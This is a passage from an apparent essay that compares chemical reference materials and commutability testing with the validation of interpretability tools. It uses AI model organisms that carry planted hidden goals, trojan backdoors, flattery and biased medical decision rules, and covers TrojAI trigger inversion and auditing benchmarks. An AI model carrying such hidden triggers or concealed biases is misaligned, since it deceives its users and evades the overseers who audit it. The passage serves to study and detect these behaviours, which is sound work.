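- **C:** the model organism processes the same text, nobody adds anything, and the oracle reads its activations at the same layer.

Each score is the share of the oracle's answers that name the behaviour. The researcher subtracts the score of a blank from each. The blank for A is a random vector of the same length, and the blank for B and C is the original model run on the same text. B/A then measures how much the context interferes, and C/B measures how much of the planted behaviour reaches the layer in readable form.

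Here are two invented results, after subtracting the blanks:

| | A | B | C | B/A | C/B | C/A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 90% | 25% | 22.5% |
| Second model | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 25% | 90% | 22.5% |

An ordinary test would report only C, and the two models would look the same. In the first, the oracle reads $v$ well in context, so the researcher should try another layer. This could plausibly help, because Szablewski and colleagues found large gaps between the two layers they tried with oracles, and neither layer was consistently better. In the second model, the signal seems to be there but the context obscures it. Choosing better text might help, as might subtracting the original model's activations before the oracle reads the result.

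Activation oracles rescale every input to a standard size, which is a plausible mechanism for this kind of suppression. If $v$ has length 3 and the context contributes a vector of length 4 at a right angle to it, the sum has length 5. After rescaling, $v$ has only 3/5 of the length it would have had alone. With a linear probe, B/A would always be 100%, because adding $v$ raises a weighted sum by the same amount in any context. The context can still shift the probe's baseline, which corresponds to the constant background that standard addition can't correct.

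The hardest part is adding the right amount. A chemist puts the same weighed quantity into all three samples, but nobody can weigh the behaviour in C. The researcher could roughly match the amounts by expression rate, lengthening $v$ until adding it makes the original model show the behaviour as often as the model organism does, and then using that length throughout. This may not work for every behaviour, since strong steering can make a model incoherent before it reaches the required rate.

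Even when $v$ has the right length, C/B may be low because the behaviour is absent from the layer or because the model organism represents it in a form that differs from $v$. The vector may also contain traces of the instruction that produced it, which would make A and B too easy to read and C/B too low. Repeating the test with a vector from a different source, such as example replies, would show how much the result depends on the source. A chemist doesn't have this problem because the clothianidin in B and C comes from the same bottle.

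## Making a reference material and deciding whether it is good enough

Instead of spiking its own samples, a laboratory can sometimes buy a reference material that someone else has already analysed, run it through the usual method and compare the result with the value on the certificate. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the rules for making these materials. *General requirements for the competence of reference material producers* (ISO, 2016) sets out what producers must be able to do, and *Reference materials* (ISO, 2024) explains how they check a material, assign its value and work out the uncertainty.

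### Seventy trout from Lake Superior

NIST's *Standard Reference Material 1946 Lake Superior Fish Tissue* is the certificate for a frozen fish powder that laboratories use to check their measurements of mercury, pesticides and industrial chemicals such as PCBs. In October 1997, NIST obtained 78 kilograms of fillets from about 70 adult lake trout. Its staff kept the fillets at −120 °C, pulverised them while frozen and turned the powder in a drum inside a freezer for two hours. They then put about 10 grams in each glass bottle.

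The mercury in the powder, like everything else NIST certifies in it, was already in the fish. A laboratory that measures this natural sample therefore has to extract mercury that built up in living tissue. But because NIST didn't add the mercury, it had to measure how much there was.

Before measuring anything, a producer needs to know that all the bottles hold the same thing. NIST took two 1-gram portions from each of ten bottles and found no significant differences in PCBs or pesticides. That result alone could also come from an imprecise measurement, so producers estimate how much the bottles differ. If each bottle supplies $n$ portions,

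$$s_{\text{bottle}}^2 = \frac{MS_{\text{between}} - MS_{\text{within}}}{n}$$

where $MS_{\text{within}}$ is the average variance among portions of the same bottle and $MS_{\text{between}}$ is $n$ times the variance of the bottle averages. Suppose, for mercury in milligrams per kilogram, that two portions per bottle give 0.000026 between bottles and 0.000018 within them. The difference is 0.000008, half of that is 0.000004, and the bottles differ with a standard deviation of 0.002. The certified values hold only for portions of at least 1 gram, because a smaller pinch might not be representative.

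The powder also has to remain stable. Users must store it at −80 °C, and the certification is valid until 31 December 2026. NIST monitors the material until then and promises to tell buyers about any important changes.

NIST assigned the values using methods that were unlikely to share the same errors. For methylmercury, the form of mercury that builds up in fish, laboratories in the United States, Germany and Slovenia used three different procedures and three different detectors. One laboratory broke the tissue down with acid in a microwave, the German laboratory distilled the methylmercury out with steam, and the third extracted it into toluene, a solvent. If steam distillation had lost a tenth of the methylmercury, the German result would have been lower than the others. The certified value is the average of the methods, 0.394 ± 0.015 milligrams per kilogram. The value for total mercury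 is 0.433 ± 0.009 milligrams per kilogram, so about 91% of the mercury is methylmercury.

### What the plus-or-minus figure covers

The uncertainty on a certificate usually combines several standard uncertainties:

$$u = \sqrt{u_{\text{char}}^2 + u_{\text{hom}}^2 + u_{\text{stab}}^2}, \qquad U = k\,u$$

Here $u_{\text{char}}$ comes from measuring the material, $u_{\text{hom}}$ from differences between bottles and $u_{\text{stab}}$ from possible change over time. With $k = 2$, the interval should contain the true value about 95% of the time. If the three parts were 0.004, 0.002 and 0.001, which are invented values, $u$ would be 0.0046 and $U$ would be 0.009, the figure on the certificate. NIST's actual calculation for mercury combines the variation between methods with the variation within each method.

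A laboratory that measures the powder needs both its own uncertainty and NIST's. Suppose it gets 0.410 with a standard uncertainty of 0.010. The shortfall is 0.023, and the test is

$$\frac{0.023}{\sqrt{0.010^2 + 0.0045^2}} \approx 2.1$$

which is just above the usual critical value of 2. The method probably reads low, with an apparent recovery of 95%.

A value with a smaller stated uncertainty isn't necessarily more trustworthy. NIST certifies the pesticide breakdown product 4,4'-DDE at 373 ± 48 micrograms per kilogram, an uncertainty of 13%. It lists PFOS, a persistent industrial chemical, at 2.19 ± 0.08, an uncertainty of under 4%, but only as a "reference value", a grade below certified whose stated uncertainty may leave out some sources of error. For certified values, NIST has investigated every source of bias that it knows of or suspects.

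The certified values are traceable to the SI, the international system of units. Chemists can also use one reference material when certifying another. According to NIST's *Standard Reference Material 1947 Lake Michigan Fish Tissue*, chemists who certified methylmercury in a second batch of trout used the Lake Superior powder as a control. Some of them also added a certified methylmercury standard enriched in one isotope of mercury.

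### Knowing the recipe or measuring the result

ISO's *Reference materials* (2023), a late draft of the standard, lists several ways to assign a value to a material. In *formulation*, the producer calculates the value from the ingredients, as when a chemist dissolves a weighed amount of pure clothianidin in solvent. The producer can also measure the material with two or more methods of demonstrated accuracy, as NIST did with the trout.

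Interpretability researchers can use only formulation, which means they know what is in a model organism because they put it there. To certify a model whose behaviour arose in ordinary training, they would need independent tools already known to be accurate, but they need the reference material to establish that accuracy. Chemists avoid this circularity by calibrating with weighed amounts of pure mercury salts, whereas interpretability researchers have no pure sample of a concealed goal to calibrate with.

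The more of a model somebody designed, the more a researcher can learn from its formulation. Researchers know the workings of some models down to each weight, but these models barely resemble a real language model. Others are much more realistic, but researchers know only a few facts about what went into their training.

### Materials with a designed answer

The simplest candidates are datasets with a known answer built in. Researchers at the Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt (PTB), Germany's national metrology institute, have built several with colleagues at universities in Berlin. These datasets are research benchmarks, not certified reference materials.

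In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2022), Wilming, Budding and colleagues tested tools that score how important each input is to a prediction. A simplified version of their problem has two inputs, $x_1 = z + d$ and $x_2 = d$, where $z$ is the quantity to predict and $d$ is unrelated noise. The best prediction is $x_1 - x_2$, so a model needs $x_2$ to remove the noise even though $x_2$ alone contains no information about $z$. Many tools marked such inputs as important. That is correct as a description of what the model uses, but a doctor who took $x_2$ for a sign of disease would be wrong. Even when researchers know exactly how the data were generated, they have to agree on what a tool should report before they can decide whether it made an error.

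These datasets specify what a model should use, but its internals remain unknown. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that builds models with known internals. It takes a short program, such as one that sorts a list or counts how often each token occurs, and produces the weights of a transformer (the type of network behind language models) that runs it. Each variable gets its own directions in the activations, so a researcher can look up where the network stores a count and check whether a tool finds it.

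Tracr's models lack nearly all the other features that make a language model hard to interpret. They are never trained, and most of their weights are zero. Trained networks often pack many concepts into overlapping directions, so a tool that relies on concepts having separate directions could work perfectly on a compiled model but fail on a trained one.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues tried to make the weights more natural while keeping the known algorithm. In *InterpBench* (2024), they trained small transformers to follow a chosen algorithm internally. During training, they ran the network on one input, replaced the activation of one part with its value from another input, and trained the network towards the output the algorithm would give after the corresponding swap. They also swapped activations in parts that the algorithm doesn't use and penalised any effect on the output. The weights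 came from gradient descent, as in a normal model, but normal training doesn't include this penalty.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) tests tools on ordinary pre-trained models with up to 8 billion weights, using tasks such as arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. Nobody designed how these models work, so the benchmark can't check most results against a known mechanism. Instead, it tests whether the parts that a tool selects reproduce the model's behaviour without the rest, or whether changing a proposed variable, such as the carried digit in a sum, changes the answer as expected. It also includes an InterpBench model, whose correct circuit is known. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than plain neurons at locating variables. The tests on ordinary models are realistic, but they replace a known value with a prediction that a good explanation should satisfy, and several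 explanations may satisfy it.

### Trojaned models from NIST

A *trojan* is a hidden change to a model that makes it misbehave when a particular trigger appears. In 2019, the US intelligence research agency IARPA announced TrojAI, a programme to detect trojans in finished models. NIST, which certified the trout, helped build the test models and ran the public leaderboard.

*Cassandra* (2020) describes two early sets of models that classified artificial traffic signs pasted onto road scenes. Half of the models were clean and half had trojans, with triggers that varied in colour, size and shape. The trojaned models were as accurate on ordinary pictures as the clean ones, so accuracy didn't reveal which models had trojans. NIST also withheld a test set that researchers could test on only by submitting their detectors.

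The programme later added language models and other kinds of AI. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) summarises its results and reports that two approaches to detection did best. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running it. It was fast and worked well on small models when there were reference models to compare with, but in large models the signs of a trojan were hard to distinguish from normal variation in the weights. *Trigger inversion* works backwards to find an input that sets off the misbehaviour. It needed far more computation but was arguably the most successful method in the programme's competitions, especially as models grew.

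Methods that worked on images often failed on text, and adapting them took considerable work. Nobody could be sure they had removed a trojan completely. For today's large language models, Reese and colleagues call detection an unsolved problem, because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. Years of well-made test samples evidently didn't produce a method that also works on the models people now worry about most.

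The clean models raised another problem, because NIST knew only that nobody had planted a trojan in them. Reese and colleagues found that ordinary training often creates "natural" trojans, for example when a model learns to associate cows with grass. An attacker can exploit such a shortcut much like a planted trigger. A detector that flagged a natural trojan could therefore be right about the model and still count as a false positive, as with the original Llama's habits in AuditBench.

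### Twins that differ in 0.08% of their training text

The Hubble models had text inserted during pre-training, which is closer to how language models acquire what they know. The inserted text totals 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller training collection and 0.016% of the larger one. Wei and colleagues found no loss of general ability compared with otherwise identical models trained without the insertions.

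To make each insertion look like any other document, they placed it in a gap between two existing documents and kept the rest of the training order nearly the same. Some texts also had a matched blank. For these, they wrote pairs of sentences with the same meaning but different wording and inserted one of each pair, chosen at random, so a later test can compare the wording in the training data with the wording left out. To check that the different kinds of insertion don't affect one another, they trained three more models, each with only one kind inserted (the copyright texts, the private information or the test questions).

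Hubble has the fullest record of these candidates. Its data, code, weights and intermediate versions are public, and randomisation lets researchers identify what an insertion caused. But its models were trained on at most 500 billion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for Llama 3. The record also doesn't cover how a model represents the texts, so a researcher can look up that a biography appeared 16 times, but not which activations hold the person's birthday.

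### Organisms that pass the wrong test

The model organisms in AuditBench and similar suites give up some of Hubble's realism to contain a whole disposition, such as flattery. Their makers usually accept a model once it shows the behaviour often enough. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, argue that this isn't sufficient. All eleven earlier projects they reviewed measured the planted behaviour, but none fully measured whether the model could still hold an ordinary conversation.

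They propose three requirements. The behaviour must appear when it should and not otherwise, the model must keep its general abilities, and its outputs and activations must look natural. For the behaviour, they compare the rate on relevant prompts with the rate on *counterfactual* prompts, which lack the feature that should set it off. For the other two, they score each organism against the model it came from:

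$$s_{\text{ability}} = \min\left(\frac{A}{A_0},\,1\right), \qquad s_{\text{reasoning}} = \min\bigl(2(1-d),\,1\bigr), \qquad s_{\text{activations}} = 1 - t$$

$A$ is the organism's result on a test of knowledge or conversation, and $A_0$ is the original model's. $d$ is a score based on how often a judge model can tell which of the two models wrote worked solutions to school maths problems. An accuracy of 50%, which is chance, gives a score of 1, and an accuracy of 77% gives 0.46. $t$ is the share of tokens related to the planted behaviour in the trace that Minder and colleagues found in activation differences.

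Wang and colleagues applied these tests to 80 of the models with hidden decision rules from *Pando*, in this case about whether to buy a car, and to 19 models from *The Model Organism Lottery*. These are some of the results:

| Models | Conversation score, share of original | Judge's accuracy on reasoning | Related tokens in the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car rule, as released | 80% to 90% | 76% to 78% | 1% to 3% |
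| Car rule, retrained with DPO | 92% to 95% | 53% to 58% | under 1% |
| Car rule, mixed with web text | 62% to 63% | 96% to 98% | 1% to 3% |
| False cake facts, from documents | 98% | 50% | 23% |
| False cake facts, from conversations mixed with other data | 72% | 58% | 0% |

The car models had learned to answer only yes or no, and harder rules did more damage. Models trained with web text mixed in, the remedy that Minder and colleagues suggested for the trace, scored much worse on conversation, though this row rests on only three models. The cake model trained without web text scores almost as well on conversation as the original but has a trace full of cooking words, while the one trained with it has no such trace but has lost over a quarter of its conversation score.

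This kind of damage can distort a test of interpretability tools. If a model organism can no longer explain its choices in ordinary language, asking it questions will fail, and any tool that reads activations will look more useful than it would on an undamaged model.

### Blending an organism with its blank

Wang and colleagues also trained new model organisms from Llama-3.1-8B to give biased answers to medical questions. The models were meant to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis if the patient was a woman, choose aggressive treatment for young patients, or prefer low doses for Asian patients. They trained 603 versions with different methods and settings, and 163 met the requirements for the behaviour.

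DPO did less harm than ordinary fine-tuning on example answers. Among the accepted models with the age bias, for instance, those trained with DPO kept 87.5% of the original Llama's accuracy on general medical questions, while those trained with ordinary fine-tuning kept 74.1%. Adding chat data made the reasoning less natural in all six comparisons. The models had picked up the chat data's formatting, so 11.1% of their maths solutions contained bulleted lists, compared with 1.5% for the original.

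Their other remedy is to *merge* the organism with the model it came from by averaging the weights:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{organism}}$$

At $q = 1$ the organism is unchanged, and at $q = 0$ the planted behaviour is gone. Lowering $q$ is like diluting a spiked sample with blank, although the effects aren't proportional. For one organism with the age bias, the behaviour was at about 75% at $q = 0.8$, no weaker than the 72% at $q = 1$. At 0.6 and below, it was too rare to meet the requirement. As $q$ fell over the whole range, accuracy on medical questions rose from 82% to 97% of the original model's.

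Merging raised the average combined score across all accepted models only slightly, from 0.958 to 0.970 for the age bias, from 0.982 to 0.987 for race and from 0.980 to 0.983 for gender. It is still worth doing because it takes almost no extra work, but most of the improvement came from choosing DPO.

The requirements treat the original model as the standard for what is natural, but a model that picked up a bias in ordinary training might also write or reason a little differently than the original. Wang and colleagues warn that developers could also train organisms to score well on these measures without making them more realistic. The behaviour test has only 50 relevant questions for each bias. A measured rate of 60%, the minimum for age and race, therefore has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so some of the 163 models probably passed by luck.

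### Do realistic organisms hide their behaviour better?

With the logit lens, Wang and colleagues found that healthier, more natural-looking organisms were easier to audit, the opposite of what one would expect. Among the 19 Lottery models, the lens gave more probability to tokens related to the planted behaviour in models that had kept more of their general knowledge. The rank correlation was +0.76, where +1 would mean that both measures put the models in the same order. It was +0.61 for conversation and +0.58 for natural reasoning.

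One of the car models had a rule that depended mainly on the brand, and it usually rejected BMWs. When the released version rejected a BMW, the token "BMW" had an average rank of 22.6 in the logit lens. After retraining with DPO, its average rank was 7.9. An AI agent given the readings from the released version concluded in four of five runs that only the price mattered. With readings from the retrained version, it found a rule with both brand and price in four of five runs. Across all 80 car models, the ones whose abilities improved most in retraining tended to gain most from the logit lens.

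The evidence is still weak. Models trained with DPO scored higher than the others on both general ability and the logit lens, so the training method may explain most of the correlation among the 19. The readings were also tiny, and the submarine model with the highest reading gave related tokens less than 0.1% of the probability.

That submarine model is the one with integrated DPO, which had the lowest reading in the table from Szablewski and colleagues. The results differ because Szablewski and colleagues subtracted an earlier model's activations before applying the lens, while Wang and colleagues used the organism's activations unchanged. When Wang and colleagues subtracted the original model's activations too, the correlations with ability almost disappeared. They were also absent with activation oracles. So the same organism can be the easiest or the hardest of its group to read, depending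 on whether the researcher subtracts a blank.

Such correlations can easily mislead. Among the car models as released, those with greater general ability gave better results with nearly every tool. But they also gave better results for an agent that saw only ten of a model's decisions and nothing from inside it, and the model's general knowledge can't have helped that agent. Some rules were simpler than they looked, so they were easier to guess, and training on them did less damage to the model's general ability. When Wang and colleagues accounted for this, the correlations vanished. The comparison before and after retraining avoids this problem because it uses the same rule both times.

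In the medical models, the direction depended on the bias. With the Jacobian lens, models with the race bias were easier to read when they had kept more medical accuracy (+0.49), but models with the gender or age bias were harder to read when they had kept more of their conversational quality (−0.40 and −0.49).

Szablewski and colleagues found behaviours from more realistic training harder to detect, at least with activation oracles and steering. Both sets of results can be right, because a model organism can be unrealistic in different ways. A trace left by fine-tuning makes the behaviour easier to find, while general damage to the model may obscure the signal a tool relies on, and an organism can have either fault or both. Nobody yet knows whether tests on model organisms make tools look better or worse than they are, so researchers can't correct for the bias.

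How openly an organism reveals its behaviour seems to matter more than any of these scores. When models with the race bias gave the biased answer, their written reasoning explicitly used the patient's race 79% of the time. The figure was 44% for gender and 9% for age. An investigator agent that could only chat with the models had the most success with race and the least with age. Testing a white-box tool only on the race models would provide little evidence of how useful it is when the reasoning doesn't reveal the bias.

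### A certificate for a model organism

No source proposes a certificate for model organisms, but setting the trout's certificate beside what researchers could already supply shows where the gaps are:

| Part of the certificate | Lake Superior trout | Model organism today |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | 70 trout, October 1997 | The original model, training data and code |
| Homogeneity | Ten bottles compared | Copies of the weights are identical, but repeated training runs are not |
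| Stability | Frozen, valid to the end of 2026 | The weights don't decay, but the software and judge model may change |
| Smallest portion | 1 gram | A minimum number of prompts |
| Assigned value | 0.433 mg of mercury per kg | The expression rate, with the rate on counterfactual prompts |
| Uncertainty | ± 0.009 | Possible for the expression rate |
| Independent methods | Two or more | Several judges for the behaviour, none for the internal state |
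| Traceability | SI units | A fixed set of prompts and a named judge |
| Intended use | Testing methods on fish and similar samples | Testing named tools on one kind of behaviour |

The uncertainty is the easiest gap to close. Suppose an organism shows its behaviour on 75% of 435 prompts. Chance in the choice of prompts gives a standard uncertainty of about 2.1 percentage points. If different judge models disagree by about 3 points and repeated training runs differ by 4, then

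$$u = \sqrt{2.1^2 + 3^2 + 4^2} \approx 5.4$$

and the certificate would read 75% ± 11 points. If it covered only one set of weights and not the recipe, the last term would drop out and leave ± 7. The 3 and the 4 are invented, but researchers could measure both with methods they already have.

Chemists use some scales that are based on an agreed test rather than on SI units. ISO notes that certified materials also support these conventional scales, which include octane number and hardness. An expression rate could be traceable to a fixed set of prompts in a similar way if researchers agreed on the prompts, the judge and the scoring. Two laboratories could then compare their organisms, even though the scale would be a convention.

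Shelf life would need more thought than the table suggests. Once researchers publish an organism and its planted behaviour, the answer may end up in a later investigator agent's training data. The agent's success would then be weak evidence that the tool works. A certificate could therefore expire for agents trained after the organism's release.

The main obstacle is assigning a value to the model's internal state. A producer could certify that a model mentions submarines in 75% of its replies about the military, but not that it represents submarines at layer 7 with a certain strength, because no independent methods of known accuracy exist to confirm it. The chemical standards would be of limited help. ISO's guidance on assigning values excludes multivariate quantities such as whole spectra, and a model's activations are also multivariate, with thousands of numbers at every token. ISO also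 leaves out statistical methods for checking the homogeneity and stability of yes-or-no properties, which would include whether a model has a hidden goal, and refers producers to a separate document for those.

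## Comparing planted samples with natural ones

A laboratory that measures NIST's trout powder correctly knows that its method works on at least one natural sample, which tests on spiked samples alone can't show. Most tests of interpretability tools have the same limitation because they use planted behaviours. Chemists have ways to check whether results from prepared samples apply to natural ones, and a few recent studies of language models have started to use behaviour that nobody planted.

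### Why a spike and a residue can behave differently

A solvent can recover almost all of a fresh spike but leave behind the part of a natural residue that has bound to the leaf, or to the soil in which it has aged.

Thompson and colleagues explain that this problem can be solved for metals, because harsh reagents can destroy the organic matter and turn all the metal, natural and added, into the same simple ions. But reagents harsh enough to free a bound pesticide might destroy the pesticide too. An isotope-labelled standard doesn't solve the problem either, because the labelled molecules never mix fully with the bound ones.

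The error can also run the other way. Vitamin D blood tests provide a measured case in which the added substance was the harder one to detect. These tests measure 25-hydroxyvitamin D, which the liver makes from the vitamin and which exists in two forms, D3 and D2. Carter, Jones and Berry (2007), in *The anomalous behaviour of exogenous 25-hydroxyvitamin D in competitive binding assays*, report what happened in July 2005, when a quality scheme sent laboratories the same human serum in three versions. One had nothing added except a little ethanol, and the others also had 50.9 nanomoles per litre of D3 or D2. These are the results for four of the seven methods:

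| Method | Laboratories | Original serum (nmol/L) | Recovery of added D3 | Recovery of added D2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDS radioimmunoassay | 21 | 36.4 | 54.2% | 29.1% |
| Nichols Advantage | 21 | 58.9 | 46.4% | 43.2% |
| DiaSorin radioimmunoassay | 53 | 39.2 | 82.1% | 83.3% |
| Mass spectrometry | 4 | 34.0 | 111.5% | 118.1% |

On the original serum, the IDS test and mass spectrometry differed by only 7%. With D3 added, the recoveries imply readings of about 64 for the IDS test and 91 for mass spectrometry. A laboratory that judged the IDS test by its spikes would have concluded that it misses almost half of the D3 in patients' blood, but the results on the original serum don't suggest this. Carter and colleagues found that neither calibration nor the ethanol seemed to explain the low recoveries. However, one serum and four mass spectrometry laboratories are limited evidence about patients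 in general.

Spikes can also give the right warning. Garnett, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Efficacy of two vitamin D immunoassays*, compared Abbott's Architect test with Roche's Cobas. The Architect recovered only 37% to 40% of added D2, and the Cobas about 70%. In 15 natural samples with more than 50 nanomoles of D2 per litre, the Architect's median result was 41% below mass spectrometry and the Cobas's was 20% above it. The spikes correctly showed which test had more trouble with D2, but not how large the errors would be, and for the Cobas not even the direction. (Part of that mismatch comes from the comparison, because both tests count D3 as well and the mass spectrometry figures covered only D2.)

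It may be realistic to hope that tests on model organisms will also rank tools correctly, even if the success rates don't carry over to natural behaviour.

### Measuring real samples a second time

Drug regulators require tests on natural samples as well as spiked ones. In the main kinds of drug trial, ICH requires *incurred sample reanalysis*, in which the laboratory measures some of the participants' blood samples again. According to ICH, these samples may behave differently from spiked blood because the drug binds to proteins differently, its breakdown products turn back into the drug, or participants are taking other medicines.

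The laboratory repeats at least 10% of the first 1,000 samples and 5% of the rest, so a trial with 2,400 samples needs 170 repeats. It uses the same method in a separate run on another day. It picks samples from around the time when the drug reached its peak and some from when the body was clearing it, and it may not pool them, because pooling could hide odd results. For each sample the laboratory then computes

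$$\%\,\text{difference} = \frac{\text{repeat} - \text{initial}}{\text{mean of the two}} \times 100$$

If a sample first read 60 and then 46, the difference is −14/53, or −26% of the mean reading. For methods that use a chromatograph, the limit is ±20%, so this repeat fails. The method passes if at least two thirds of the repeats are within the limit, which means at least 114 out of 170. For *ligand-binding assays*, which capture the drug with an antibody or a similar molecule, the limit is ±30%. Even if the method passes, the laboratory should investigate further if, say, every repeat from one participant failed.

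This rule tests consistency, not accuracy. It can detect a breakdown product that turns back into the drug between the two runs, but a method that misses the same bound 40% of the drug every time will still pass.

No source proposes such a rule for interpretability tools, but it would take little work to adopt. A developer who has run a natural-language autoencoder on a thousand real conversations could repeat a hundred of them on another day and count how often the tool's main finding recurs. The tool writes its paragraphs with some randomness, so the findings may differ between runs. This check doesn't require knowing what the model was really representing, so a tool that invented the same Korean chronicle every time would pass.

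### What commutability means and how to test it

A more informative check uses two measurement procedures. The International Vocabulary of Metrology, the standard dictionary of measurement terms, defines a reference material as commutable if the relation between the two procedures' results on the material closely matches the relation between their results on other specified samples. In medicine, these other samples come from patients.

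Miller, Schimmel and colleagues (2018), in *IFCC Working Group Recommendations for Assessing Commutability Part 1*, describe how to test this on behalf of the international federation of clinical chemists. The laboratory collects the material and a set of typical patient samples, and measures all of them with both procedures. In the simplest case, the two procedures differ by about the same amount $b$ on every patient sample. The laboratory then computes

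$$D = b_{\text{material}} - b_{\text{natural}}, \qquad U = 2\sqrt{u_{\text{material}}^2 + u_{\text{natural}}^2}$$

where $b_{\text{natural}}$ is the average difference on the patient samples and each $u$ is a standard uncertainty. If the whole range from $D - U$ to $D + U$ lies within a limit set in advance, the material is commutable for that pair. If the whole range lies outside, it is not commutable, and if the range crosses the limit, the result is indeterminate.

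The limit should depend on how large an error must be to affect a doctor's decision. Older tests based the limit on how widely patient results scattered, so imprecise procedures made it easier for a material to pass. *IFCC Working Group Recommendations for Assessing Commutability Part 2* applies one medically relevant limit to every pair of procedures.

In the vitamin D scheme, the IDS test read 2.4 units above mass spectrometry on the original serum and about 27 units below it on the serum with added D3. $D$ is therefore about −29, although a proper test would need many natural sera rather than one.

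Organisers who compare laboratories using a control material that is not commutable can blame good instruments for a fault in the material. *Commutability of Possible External Quality Assessment Materials for Cardiac Troponin Measurement* tested control materials that a quality programme had used in 2013 for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases and that doctors measure to diagnose heart attacks. The control materials were not commutable for any pair of tests, with errors from −83% to +944% relative to what patient samples would predict. At the upper end, a laboratory could get about ten times the predicted value on the control material even if its test agreed with others on patient samples.

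Preparations of a troponin standard from NIST were commutable for only two of six pairs, so certification does not guarantee commutability. Pools of leftover patient serum were commutable for all six.

Calibration can carry the error into patients' results. *Commutability of Cytomegalovirus WHO International Standard in Different Matrices* compared the World Health Organization's standard for this common virus with samples from 20 infected patients. Diluting the patient samples in whole blood did not change their results, but the standard read about 2.5 times too low when diluted the same way. A laboratory that calibrated its test with the standard in whole blood would therefore report about 2.5 times the true amount of virus in its patients.

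Whether a material is judged commutable depends partly on the rule used. In *Comparability of thyroid-stimulating hormone immunoassays using fresh frozen human sera*, the same control materials were commutable for three of seven pairs of tests under an older rule and for five under the IFCC's. A material can also avoid being judged non-commutable because there is too little evidence. *Commutability study on three CRMs evaluating their suitability for calibration* found no significant error in 35 of 40 comparisons for metals in blood, but many of the verdicts were inconclusive.

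### An invented example with two tools

The same test could work for interpretability tools, although no source reports using it this way. Suppose an activation oracle and a sparse autoencoder each give the percentage of a model's conversations in which they detect flattery. A researcher runs both on six ordinary models, which picked up some flattery in normal training, and on three model organisms trained to flatter. The researcher decides beforehand to accept a $D$ of up to 10 points.

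On the ordinary models, the oracle's readings exceed the autoencoder's by 6, 5, 8, 5, 7 and 5 points. The average difference is 6.0, with a standard uncertainty of 0.5. The uncertainty for each organism, estimated from repeated runs, is 1.5, so $U$ is about 3.

| | Oracle | Autoencoder | Difference | $D \pm U$ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six ordinary models | 25 to 51 | 17 to 46 | 6 on average | | |
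| Organism A | 50 | 20 | 30 | 24 ± 3 | Not commutable |
| Organism B | 40 | 32 | 8 | 2 ± 3 | Commutable |
| Organism C | 44 | 29 | 15 | 9 ± 3 | Indeterminate |

A team that compared the tools on organism A would conclude that the oracle is far more sensitive than the autoencoder, but the oracle's lead is a fifth as large on ordinary models. One possible reason for the difference is that organism A carries a trace of its fine-tuning data that only the oracle detects.

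To run this test, the researcher doesn't need to know how much any ordinary model really flatters, just as a hospital doesn't need to know the true amount of troponin in a patient's blood. That makes commutability one of the few laboratory checks on natural samples that interpretability researchers could adopt now. But it requires two tools that measure the same thing on a common scale. If the oracle counts politeness as flattery and the autoencoder doesn't, no model organism will match every ordinary model. Sandberg, Fauskanger and colleagues, in *Recommendations for Setting a Criterion and Assessing Commutability of Sample Materials*, address the same problem in blood tests by setting in advance how large such differences may be.

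Many existing model organisms would probably fail this comparison. Szablewski and colleagues found that different tools ranked organisms differently, even when the organisms had the same behaviour and expressed it at similar rates. The relation between two tools' results therefore depends on how the organism was trained, so the relations from different training methods can't all match the one in ordinary models.

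A team that uses only one tool has an easier task. Miller and colleagues note that a manufacturer's own calibrator doesn't need to be commutable if it is used with only one procedure, because the manufacturer can correct for a known and constant error. But someone must have measured natural samples to know the error.

### Natural behaviours from ordinary conversations

*Would this change your answer?* describes the nearest thing to such a comparison, an experiment from August 2026 that took three tools with a good record on planted behaviours and tried them on natural ones. The natural behaviours come from CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), an automated procedure that looks for odd behaviour in a model's replies and then edits the prompts to find the cause.

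The target model answers each of 4,714 prompts 30 times. About nine in ten prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the replies and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question for judging whether a single reply shows the behaviour, and this question stays fixed for the rest of the investigation.

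Opus then edits the prompt, usually in 10 to 15 different ways, and the model answers each edited prompt another 30 times. In one case, Google's open model Gemma-3-27B was explaining code with a function called randomNum(max, min). Gemma wrote that the inputs 10 and 2 give numbers from 2 to 9, when they give numbers from 2 to 11. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 replies. The misleading input names were evidently the cause. After Opus renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30 replies, while removing all the surrounding code made no real difference.

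Each investigation produces up to four claims, each about an edit expected to change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. The researchers labelled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out anything in between. This gap reduces the risk of mislabelling a claim by chance. With 30 replies, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 9 points, and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 13 points.

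The researchers then removed claims with a vague cause and edits that changed several things at once. They also had an agent make each edit again from its description alone, and dropped the roughly 10% of claims that did not hold up. This resembles incurred sample reanalysis, but ICH counts a failed repeat against the method, whereas the researchers removed the claim from the test. The tools' results were no better on the unfiltered set.

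This left 1,294 claims for Gemma and 1,497 for the smaller open model Qwen3-8B. An AI agent read the original conversation and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In other runs it could also use an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder up to five times per claim. The scores for Gemma are AUROCs, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing:

| Agent | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
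|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

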